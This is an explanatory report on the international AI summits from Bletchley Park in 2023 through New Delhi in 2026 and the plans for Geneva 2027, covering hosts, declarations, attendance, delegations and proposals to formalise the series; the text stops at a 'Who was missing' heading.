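# International AI summits since Bletchley Park: who takes part, bilateral meetings, and the many forums of AI governance

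## The four AI summits and the ideas needed to follow them

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which political leaders, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom hosted the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, its codebreaking centre during the Second World War. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, roughly six months to a year apart. The series has no founding treaty, list of members or permanent staff, and continues because governments keep offering to host the next meeting. Participants at Bletchley Park agreed to hold further summits in South Korea and France. In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028, as Digital Watch reported in *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*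 (2026).

Governments also discuss AI in many other places, from the United Nations to the G7 group of rich democracies. Here, "forum" means any standing or recurring body in which governments discuss AI, with or without formal membership. The summit series is also a forum, and a recent one.

### Summits, sherpas, declarations and treaties

Strictly, a summit is a meeting of heads of state or government. Diplomats also use the word more loosely, for meetings where some countries send their leaders and others send ministers or deputies, as happens at the AI summits. The AI summits also include people who don't represent a state. On the first day at Bletchley Park, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups (such as charities and campaigners) held round-table discussions. On the second, leaders and their deputies met AI developers and civil society representatives, according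 to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

Dozens of governments cannot draft a text together in two days, so officials do most of the drafting beforehand. An official who prepares a summit and negotiates its text for a leader is called a sherpa, after the Himalayan people known for guiding climbers. Sherpas circulate drafts, find out which phrases other governments cannot accept, bargain over wording, and try to leave at most a sentence or two for their leaders to settle.

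The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, appointed Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's Representatives for the first AI summit. When Bletchley Park announced that it would be the venue, it said the pair would "spearhead talks and negotiations" over the following three months. Formal talks with governments and leading AI companies began in early September. The countries agreed their declaration on 1 November, the first of the summit's two days, so its wording was already settled before the leaders' discussions on the second day.

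A declaration of this kind is a political text. A government that endorses it and later ignores it may lose face or trust but breaks no law. A treaty binds states under international law. Governments sign it, many need their parliament's consent before they ratify it, and a state that breaks it answers legally to the other parties. Although nobody can enforce a declaration, governments can agree one in weeks, and two rivals can endorse the same one without asking any legislature.

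*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is worded differently from a treaty. The countries "affirm", "welcome", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve", but they never use "shall", the usual verb for a treaty obligation. The qualifiers "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times, and there is no clause on ratification or entry into force. The text ends with a list of the countries "represented" and a note that New Zealand joined in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. Negotiations on a separate AI treaty were already under way at the time of the summit in the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation.

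Summits also produce a weaker document, the chair's summary. The host issues it on its own authority, so it can include ideas the participants never agreed on. The British summary lists eight matters for later sessions and includes proposals that are not in the declaration. Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis. Someone suggested that governments might, in certain circumstances, treat a model as dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Another idea was that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch.

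### Frontier AI

The first summit dealt with one class of technology, frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defines it as general-purpose models that can perform many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day.

The definition contains no figure for size, computing power or test scores, so a model can stop counting as frontier AI simply because better ones arrive. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023), published a week before the summit, drew its examples mainly from the large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to read and write) behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Officials added that future frontier systems might use a different technology.

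Narrow AI, unlike a general-purpose model, performs a single task or a small set of tasks. The organisers did not rule it out, reasoning that nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be. The countries at Bletchley Park likewise extended their declaration's concern with frontier AI to specific narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

The summit focused mainly on two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person with bad intentions gets help from an AI system, for example with a biological weapon or a cyber-attack. Loss of control means that an advanced system does not act in line with human values and intentions. One reason officials worried about both was that even developers find it hard to predict what their next model will be able to do.

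Misinformation, bias, discrimination and the loss of jobs to automation were not on the main agenda, and the UK government explained why. It considered that existing international processes and national policy were the best places for these problems, and it wanted the summit to complement that work without duplicating it. It pointed to four bodies or processes already at work on AI:

- the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body of mostly wealthy countries
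- the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which a group of governments had launched in 2020
- the Council of Europe
- the Hiroshima Process, through which the G7 was writing a code of conduct for AI developers

So from the start, the case for a new forum rested on dividing the work with the old ones. Not everyone at Bletchley Park was content with this. By the UK government's own account, participants differed over which risks should come first, and they wanted governments to tackle present harms as energetically as those at the frontier.

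### How the first summit came about

Governments were discussing AI well before Bletchley Park. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea hosted a summit in The Hague on military uses of AI, with about 60 countries. The British summit was new in focusing on the safety of general-purpose systems, which the public had only recently become interested in. OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com, 2025) says it soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history.

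The political response accelerated in May 2023. G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, favoured a shared approach to AI. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of three leading developers in Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", meaning dangers to the survival of humanity. The statement also described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion, but did not mention a summit.

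Six days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people had signed it, including all three of Sunak's visitors and the two most-cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Critics objected that scientists should focus on the known harms of AI rather than speculation. Some suspected that the companies wanted publicity or a role in writing their own regulation. Sunak shared the statement online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this".

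The meeting and the statement may be more closely connected than their dates suggest. Billy Perrigo's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (TIME, 2025) describes the Downing Street meeting from the accounts of two people with knowledge of it. After polite talk about the British economy, Sunak surprised his guests by turning to risk. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he invited them to a summit in November. But the statement was not published until the following week. The three executives may well have signed it before then, or the sources may have combined two conversations. The official record does confirm that risk came up at the meeting.

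Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington for talks with President Joe Biden. In the government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, officials cited the experts' warning of the week before, and Sunak argued that no country could deal with the technology alone. They also argued that Britain was a good host because it ranked third in AI, behind the United States and China, and could act more quickly outside the European Union. The announcement also had a commercial side, with news that Palantir, an American data company, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development, and a mention of the new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic.

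In September the government published five objectives for the summit. It wanted a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for continuing international cooperation, safety measures for individual organisations to adopt, joint research on testing and standards, and a showcase of what safe AI could do for the world. The second objective implied work beyond a single event, and the countries at Bletchley Park ended their declaration by saying they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

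### The series so far

The Bletchley Park summit was deliberately small. The organisers planned for about 100 participants, and about 150 came. Later hosts admitted many more people, although the available figures are hard to compare because some count people and others count national delegations. New Delhi also had a trade exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors, and the organisers extended the event by a day because of the crowds. The Swiss communications office, BAKOM, gives the dates for Geneva in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

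| Dates | Host and place | Official name | Approximate attendance | Main texts from governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom, Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | 150 people; 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration; chair's summary; statement on safety testing |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-host, Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU at leaders' level; 27 and the EU at ministers' level | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
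| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair, Paris | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 16–21 February 2026 | India, New Delhi | India AI Impact Summit | Delegations from over 100 countries, with more than 20 heads of state and 60 ministers | New Delhi Declaration |
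| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland, Geneva | Geneva AI Summit | Still to come | Still to come |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Still to come | Still to come | Still to come |

The summits' official themes changed along with their names. In 2023 safety was in the title and took up nearly the whole agenda. In Seoul it became one of three aims, alongside innovation and inclusivity. France replaced "safety" with "action" and emphasised innovation, practical use and economic opportunity. It also widened the list of risks to include AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and covered the dangers of general-purpose AI under a strand called "Trust in AI". India chose "impact" and organised its summit around People, Planet and Progress, with seven working groups, including one on safe and trusted AI. The Swiss theme for 2027 is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and safe use of AI falls under the second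 of its two priorities.

This history raises three questions. The first is which governments, companies and other groups take part, and how much the host decides this. The second is what bilateral meetings add, since leaders who travel to a summit also meet privately, and the United States and China can discuss AI without a summit. The third is whether having so many forums helps governments coordinate on AI safety or hinders them. Britain justified a new forum in 2023 by promising not to duplicate the others, and governments have created several more since then.

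## How a host country shapes a summit

The host government controls nearly every step in organising an AI summit. It volunteers for the job, pays for the event, invites the guests, chooses the themes and writes the first draft of the declaration. In most international bodies, the host's freedom would be limited by the other members or by a secretariat, a permanent office that organises meetings, keeps records and checks whether governments have kept their promises. The AI summits have neither members nor a secretariat, so the host mainly has to worry about whether people will come and whether they will sign the declaration.

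### Becoming host, paying and inviting

A government becomes host by offering, as Switzerland did. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, attended the summits at Bletchley Park and in Paris, and mentioned in Paris that Switzerland would like to host one, according to a 2025 press release from the Swiss Federal Council, the country's seven-member government. The Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), released in January, confirmed the offer and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit in February. By then Swiss officials had finished their preparations, in close contact with India, and secured the funding.

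The Emirates were involved early too. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Abdullah bin Zayed meets Swiss Confederation President* describes a meeting at which the Emirati foreign minister and President Guy Parmelin discussed holding the 2027 summit in Geneva and the 2028 summit in the Emirates. The meeting apparently took place before the New Delhi summit, since the minister congratulated Parmelin on his election. The Swiss public broadcaster Swissinfo reported that Parmelin told a session of leaders and ministers in New Delhi that Switzerland was "ready to host", but by then there was probably little left to decide.

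*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls this way of choosing hosts ad hoc. The policy memo, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, is the most detailed study of how the series works. It points out that participants struggle to plan across several summits when they don't know who will run them, and that hosts differ a lot in money and contacts.

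The host also pays for the summit, because the series has no members to collect dues from. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million. Switzerland will accept sponsorship. The government has promised that sponsors will have no influence on the summit's direction, official agenda or political results, but no outside body will check that it keeps this promise.

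Hosts have usually decided who attends. At Bletchley Park, Britain invited ministers from all the participating countries to the first day and a smaller group of leaders to the second, and the smaller group agreed a separate statement on safety testing. By choosing who attended each day, Britain also chose who could shape each text. South Korea kept the same two groups. France invited far more countries and gave company executives a prominent place, and it gave executives a prominent place again when it hosted the G7 in June 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a working lunch at the G7 between leaders and technology executives, and traces the practice to the Paris summit.

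### Four hosts and four agendas

Britain's reasons for restricting its summit to frontier AI did not persuade some academics. In reactions that the University of Oxford collected in 2023, one complaint was that the narrow focus ignored an exceptional body of research on AI's risks. It added that frontier AI "should not be used as an excuse" to leave the known harms of today's systems unregulated. Robert Trager, later one of the memo's main authors, was more positive and counted the new safety institutes among the summit's concrete results.

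The Seoul Declaration describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals. The change from Bletchley Park was modest, probably because Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's work on Bletchley Park, was one of Britain's two lead negotiators for Seoul.

France made a bigger change to the agenda, adding strands on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture, many of which have no special connection to frontier AI. The Paris statement calls for open AI models, and eTrade for all noted that France used the summit to celebrate Mistral, its leading developer of such models.

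Safety received less attention at the Paris summit than at earlier ones. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction and that the organisers moved discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room. RUSI also found discussion of present harms "notably muted", which likely disappointed anyone who had hoped the wider agenda would bring them more attention.

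India, the first host from the developing world, chose the themes People, Planet and Progress and gave official status to events that outsiders organised in the months before the summit. *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* (Oxford Martin School, 2025) describes one of these events, a closed-door meeting in New Delhi called "Science, Safety and Society", which the Oxford group ran with two think tanks. So safety researchers still had a place in the programme, but they depended on an Indian ministry for it.

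Velasco and colleagues concluded that the main focus of the first three summits had largely followed the host's national priorities. The New Delhi summit also fits this pattern.

### Writing the text and following it up

The host has less control over the declaration than over the agenda, because other governments can refuse to endorse it. In Paris the organisers' draft leaked and was widely discussed by the first morning. RUSI judged it vague, with no firm commitments and hardly any reference to the aims of Bletchley Park. RUSI also cites a report in The Times that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If so, France did not concede everything. The final text, which the United States did not sign, has "sustainable" in its title and refers to the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

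Follow-up depends on the next host. In Seoul, governments persuaded AI companies to promise that they would present their risk management frameworks in Paris. The next summit gave the companies a deadline, which Velasco and colleagues count as a strength of regular meetings. But a different government, with other interests, would be chairing the summit by then, and there was no permanent staff to make sure the companies followed through.

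The UN's Global Dialogue, a meeting of all member states on AI governance, started with more of this organisational structure. According to the United Nations (2026), four UN bodies provide a joint secretariat. Three weeks before the first session opened in July 2026, the organisers already knew that the second would take place in New York in May 2027.

### The Oxford proposal for fixed rules

Velasco and colleagues published their memo a week before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors, who don't all agree with every recommendation, include researchers in Beijing and Shanghai, a policy specialist at Google DeepMind, de Zoete and Yoshua Bengio. Organisers of earlier summits joined a workshop for the memo. Velasco and colleagues thought the first two summits had gone well, partly because the hosts knew a lot about AI safety, and worried that later hosts might not.

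They broke the design of the series down into five elements:

| Element | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the host | Fixed rotation among core members; a vote on bids; rotation between regions; joint hosting by two or more countries | Bids within a regional rotation, settled two years ahead |
| Secretariat | The host, with a small working group; a small team kept on across several summits; a permanent office independent of the host | The small team |
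| Participants | The host's choice; members who meet set criteria; a core group plus the host's guests; every country | Two tracks, one for a core group and one for wider participation |
| Agenda | The host's choice; parallel workstreams; joint planning by three successive hosts; an international steering committee | Joint planning, with a roadmap for several years |
| Frequency | Yearly, with working groups in between; roughly every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting |

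The two tracks matter most. In the first, a core group of governments would negotiate on frontier AI. The memo suggests 15 countries and the European Union: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Possible criteria for membership include a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its pool of experts and its regulation. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps only as observers. In the second track, the host would set the agenda, and a much larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

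The argument for two tracks is that a small group can reach agreements that a large one can't, but on its own would look like a rich countries' club. Two tracks would give the summit series some of the advantages of each. The drawback is that most governments would have no vote on frontier AI, although its risks cross borders.

The list is also hard to reconcile with the hosting rules. Only core members could bid, and hosting would rotate among regions, yet the list includes no African or Latin American country. It also omits Switzerland, so a strict reading of the rules would have excluded Geneva, even though the paper favours neutral venues because the major AI powers are more likely to attend. The paper does call for regular reviews of membership.

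The previous, present and next hosts would provide continuity by working together as a "troika", an arrangement borrowed from the G20. They would plan the agenda, a steering committee of core members would set the part on frontier AI, and each host would keep the final say over what its own summit produced. The memo does not explain what happens when the committee wants a safety commitment and the host doesn't, which is probably when rules would matter most.

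The paper takes a middle course on the secretariat, between relying on the host's staff and creating an independent office. The lightest option is for the host's own staff to do everything, but much of their knowledge is lost when they leave. An independent office would keep more of that knowledge and could track commitments, but governments would have to negotiate its funding and location. The OECD could house it, for example, but China is not a member and might not trust it.

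The AI summits also began before there was an organisation to run them. Governments normally found the organisation first, and its secretariat then calls the meetings, as with the UN climate conferences. The memo therefore recommends a small team that stays on from summit to summit and works with staff appointed by the host. The team could grow later if governments wanted more from it.

De Zoete soon wanted a faster timetable than the memo's yearly one. After Paris, he argued that the world needed a summit every six months because new models now came out every quarter. "We can't wait 12 months," he wrote, in remarks quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*. The intervals have grown instead, from a year between Paris and New Delhi to the 16 months that will pass between New Delhi and Geneva.

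In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues published *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, an update that reviewed what governments had done. The series had grown and had hosts through 2028, but its governance was still informal, hosts still drove the agenda and the secretariat was still ad hoc. Velasco and colleagues thought this limited the series' long-term effect on policy, and again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings.

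The original memo allowed six months to name three hosts and start on a secretariat, and a year to agree rules on participation and handovers. Governments have completed the first of these steps, naming the hosts, and it took them about a year.

Hosts have developed a looser kind of handover, without formal rules. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit after holding the previous one, and India co-chaired the Paris summit before holding the next. Switzerland prepared its summit in contact with India and plans to work with the Emirates, so the three governments already resemble a troika. This arrangement passes on experience, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep frontier AI on the agenda.

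### The case for leaving hosts free

Formal rules might weaken the political will that brought leaders to the summits. A prime minister or president who can design a summit around national interests has good reason to put time and prestige into it. That prestige, and the public attention a summit draws, help negotiators press other governments and companies for commitments. A host carrying out a committee's roadmap would have less reason to make the effort, and other governments might stay away from a body that constrained them.

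Velasco and colleagues raise this objection and accept much of it. They write that sustained political will matters more than any particular design, and that the flexible format helped win support at the start. But they doubt that flexibility deserves all the credit, since the leaders of Britain and France put a lot of personal effort into their summits. They propose adding rules gradually and only where continuity matters most. The frontier track would become more formal, while hosts would keep their own track, final authority over results and the freedom to invite guests.

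Events since then support both sides. Paris and New Delhi drew more countries than ever without any formal rules, so the objection is right that freedom attracts hosts and guests. But attendance was never the main worry. The 2026 update warns that public engagement may grow at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI, and the treatment of the safety report in Paris suggests that this is a real risk. A gradual approach seems reasonable, but somebody has to take the first step, and each host would give up some of its own freedom to benefit its successors.

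### Geneva 2027

The next summit takes place at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. On 12 August 2026 the Swiss Federal Council set the summit's direction and appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate. Gianotti led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025. The council says she is in overall charge of coordination and will help shape the programme, bring in senior participants from Switzerland and abroad, and encourage initiatives that could become summit results. Rösti's ministry, which covers the environment, transport, energy and communications, leads the preparatory work with the foreign and economics ministries.

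The government has also asked outsiders for ideas. At its invitation, the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace brought together about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society on 1 April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. Participants thought Switzerland could not compete on scale, but that its strength was being trusted as a host. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) recommends practical governance and tools that stay useful after the summit. BAKOM says a series of preliminary events called "Road to Geneva" is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

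Swiss officials have described the purpose of the 2027 Geneva summit in several ways. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that Parmelin said in New Delhi that it would focus on AI and international law and help build commonly accepted global rules. He also urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. In June, officials linked the summit to a rules-based international order, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*.

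In early July, Federal Councillor Albert Rösti spoke of including developing countries and making AI governance "operational", according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Two days later he welcomed international governance of AI provided it was "minimal", as Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reported. In September he told a business audience that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. He expected success despite a fairly small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

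These aims can coexist in a two-day programme, but they would not all lead to the same declaration. The August announcement covers prosperity and trustworthy, responsible and safe use, but not international law. Swiss ministers may still return to international law, since they have deliberately kept the plan open to new developments in AI.

The Emirates' role in the Geneva summit is also a little unclear. In Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), the Emirati state news agency announced that the country would co-chair it. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi meets President of Swiss Confederation* mentions only Swiss "interest in partnering", and the Federal Council's August announcement does not mention the Emirates. Whether the Emirates will help write the agenda and the text or mainly watch and learn also matters for the 2028 summit, which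 they will host.

Some Swiss politicians want the government to aim higher. In November, Gerhard Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament, wrote in *Parldigi direkt*, a column on the Swiss news site Inside IT, that the summit must produce more than a group photo. He asks for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks from AI, like those that exist for nuclear energy, major banks and dangerous chemical and biological substances. He also asks for norms and standards, with the capacity to test models independently, because developers still largely check their own.

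Andrey suggests that the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could examine AI systems, much as a laboratory in Spiez examines chemical and biological agents, and that Geneva could become the place where governments negotiate rules for critical AI, as Basel is for banking. Members of every group in parliament have backed a motion for this level of ambition and the money to support it. He says the Federal Council hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament adopt the motion.

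## Which governments, companies and groups were in the room

AI summits have several kinds of session, each open to different people. Leaders' sessions are for heads of state or government, or whoever they send, plus a few company executives. Ministers' sessions include more countries and usually some researchers and campaigners. Summits now also have an open programme of exhibitions, talks and side events. An attendance total can therefore include both a prime minister and a student who visited the trade hall in New Delhi.

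| Summit | Leaders | Ministers | Open programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with 10 companies | 28 countries and the EU, with companies, researchers and civil society | None at the venue; preparatory talks elsewhere |
| Seoul, 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU, online | 20 governments on the official list, in person | AI Global Forum, held alongside |
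| Paris, 2025 | Plenary session in the Grand Palais; more than 80 governments at the summit | No separate figure | A week of side events with thousands of people |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Plenary session; about 20 leaders at the summit | More than 45 ministerial delegations expected | Exhibition with at least 500,000 visitors |

### Bletchley Park and the invitation to China

Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives, said the first summit would be small because the venue could not hold many people and he wanted a tighter discussion than the huge UN climate conferences allow (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, 2023). He planned a rough balance between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society.

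The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, last updated the day before the summit, has 27 governments besides the host, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry bodies and seven international organisations. It doesn't name any individuals. When a Labour MP asked for names in January 2024, the government replied that it was still working through data protection rules and would publish a more detailed list.

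China's invitation was controversial. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, pressed him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and would not keep to any agreement. Sunak said in a speech on 26 October that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. Both could be right, since China might be an unreliable partner and an agreement without it would still leave out the world's second-largest AI industry.

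As a compromise, Britain invited China to the first day only. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the delegation and told the opening session that countries of every size had an equal right to develop and use AI. The list also included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. According to the UK government, the policies participants raised as examples included China's domestic rules and the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing had launched two weeks earlier.

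The group was much smaller on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Ten companies took part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. No Chinese company took part, nor did India or any government from Africa or Latin America.

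The subject helps explain the guest list. These governments were discussing how to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, and they planned to work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Few American or British officials would have wanted to discuss that with China. But the exclusion of India, a democracy with a large technology sector, is harder to explain by security. It probably had more to do with where the leading developers were and which countries Britain usually works with.

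The participants promised to share test results, where they safely could, with countries outside the group where a model was going to be deployed. They also said they would consider helping developing countries build their own testing capacity, but both promises depended on the smaller group's goodwill.

The UK government told Parliament that the 28 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration represented most of the world's population and economy. That was true, largely because China and India were among them. The governments at the second day's session on testing represented about one in seven of the world's people.

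### Seoul keeps the two groups apart

This division was more visible at the Seoul summit because the leaders met online and the ministers met in person the next day. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) names the same ten countries and the EU that met on the second day at Bletchley Park.

The leaders' session lasted 102 minutes, from 8.30 to 10.12 p.m. Japan time, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That would come to about nine minutes for each delegation even if nobody else spoke, so there can't have been much negotiation. Others also attended, including the UN, the OECD and companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. The Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, sent a video message, according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* (Prime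 Minister's Office of Japan, 2024).

China again had a place in the ministers' meeting but not the leaders' meeting, The Korea Times reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). Chinese officials, academics, companies and civil society took part in person and joined the talks on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

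Sources disagree on how many countries were at the ministers' session. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* counts 19, plus the UN and the European Commission. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has 20 governments, though the UK government expected 30 in the programme it published alongside the list. The often-cited figure of 27 countries and the EU comes from the names on the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Those names are a poor guide to who was in the room, because eight of the 27 countries are not on the participants list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. They may have joined remotely, sent someone late, or only added their names.

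Every group had fewer entries on the official list for Seoul than for Bletchley Park six months earlier, but civil society and academia had the largest drop, from 46 to nine. Industry fell from 40 to 18, which left it with twice as many entries as they had. The format may explain some of the difference. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the event a "mini summit" and notes that South Korea ran a separate AI Global Forum at the same place on the second day, with mostly the same participants.

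### Paris and New Delhi open the doors

France wanted a much bigger gathering. President Emmanuel Macron's office said the summit should be more than a conversation between the United States and China and let France, Europe and other countries be heard, according to Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025).

About 90 countries received invitations, according to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a January 2025 analysis for the research group GovAI. More than 80 governments came, by the count in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*. The "over 100 countries" in the official statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) is a looser measure because it covers everyone present, including researchers and company staff, not only delegations.

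Outsiders could also contribute to the preparations. A steering committee brought together about 30 countries and international institutions, according to France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit*. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaign groups, also sat on the committee, and it describes regular working groups and open calls for ideas. Taking part in the preparations was probably more useful to an organisation than attending the summit at the Grand Palais, since the main themes were fixed by February.

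The New Delhi summit was larger still. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) puts attendance at about 600,000 people, with delegations from more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations. In News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026), the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave a figure of more than 500,000 for the exhibition. Either number is far higher than attendance at Bletchley Park, but hardly any of these people took part in the diplomacy. The organisers closed the venue to the public on 19 February, when the leaders held their plenary session, which annoyed people who had registered for that day.

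Diplomatic attendance was also large. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, counts more than 20 heads of state, 60 ministers and 500 AI leaders. "Heads of state" is too broad a term, since the 20 names on the Indian foreign ministry's advance list, published in the High Commission of India, Colombo's *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), include three vice-presidents and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi. The list also mentions ministerial delegations from over 45 countries. If more than 100 countries came, perhaps a third of them sent neither a leader nor a minister.

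### Who led the main delegations

The rank of a delegation's leader is a rough sign of how much a government cares and what it wants. The British lists for the first two summits name only governments, so the table has some gaps for Seoul.

| Delegation | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Vice President Kamala Harris | Harris, online | Vice President JD Vance | Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office |
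| China | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology | An official, at the ministers' session only | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Chen Jiachang, vice-minister of science and technology |
| United Kingdom | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, host | Sunak, online co-chair; Michelle Donelan, technology secretary, with the ministers | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | No British leader on India's list |
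| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission | European Commission; no name on the official list | Von der Leyen | No EU leader on India's list |
| India | Rajeev Chandrasekhar, junior technology minister | Ministers' session; no name on the official list | Prime Minister Narendra Modi, co-chair | Modi, host |

The 2025 Paris summit brought together the most senior pairing of US and Chinese representatives, so wider access didn't drive the two powers away that year. The 2026 New Delhi summit was far larger, but the US and Chinese representatives there were less senior, so wider access didn't keep the two countries' top politicians coming.

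A delegation's seniority can be a misleading guide to its focus on safety, though. Vance was as senior as Harris, but RTÉ reported that President Donald Trump was not sending the US AI Safety Institute, the government's specialists in testing models, to Paris. For New Delhi, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists Kratsios alongside Jacob Helberg from the State Department, William Kimmitt from the Commerce Department and the ambassador, Sergio Gor. They came mainly to promote exports of American AI, not to work on safety testing.

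*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes China's presence in New Delhi as smaller and quieter than in Paris, where China's new AI safety association had made a conspicuous debut. It suggests this was partly because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday.

Chinese experts still helped prepare the summit. I-AIIG (2026), an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that its vice-dean, Liang Zheng, sat on one of India's seven working groups, took part in several rounds of preparation and submitted detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. A colleague, Wang Jingyu, attended the working group meetings and an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety. This earlier work on the documents may well have mattered more than the visible part of China's involvement, a short speech by a vice-minister.

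### Who was missing

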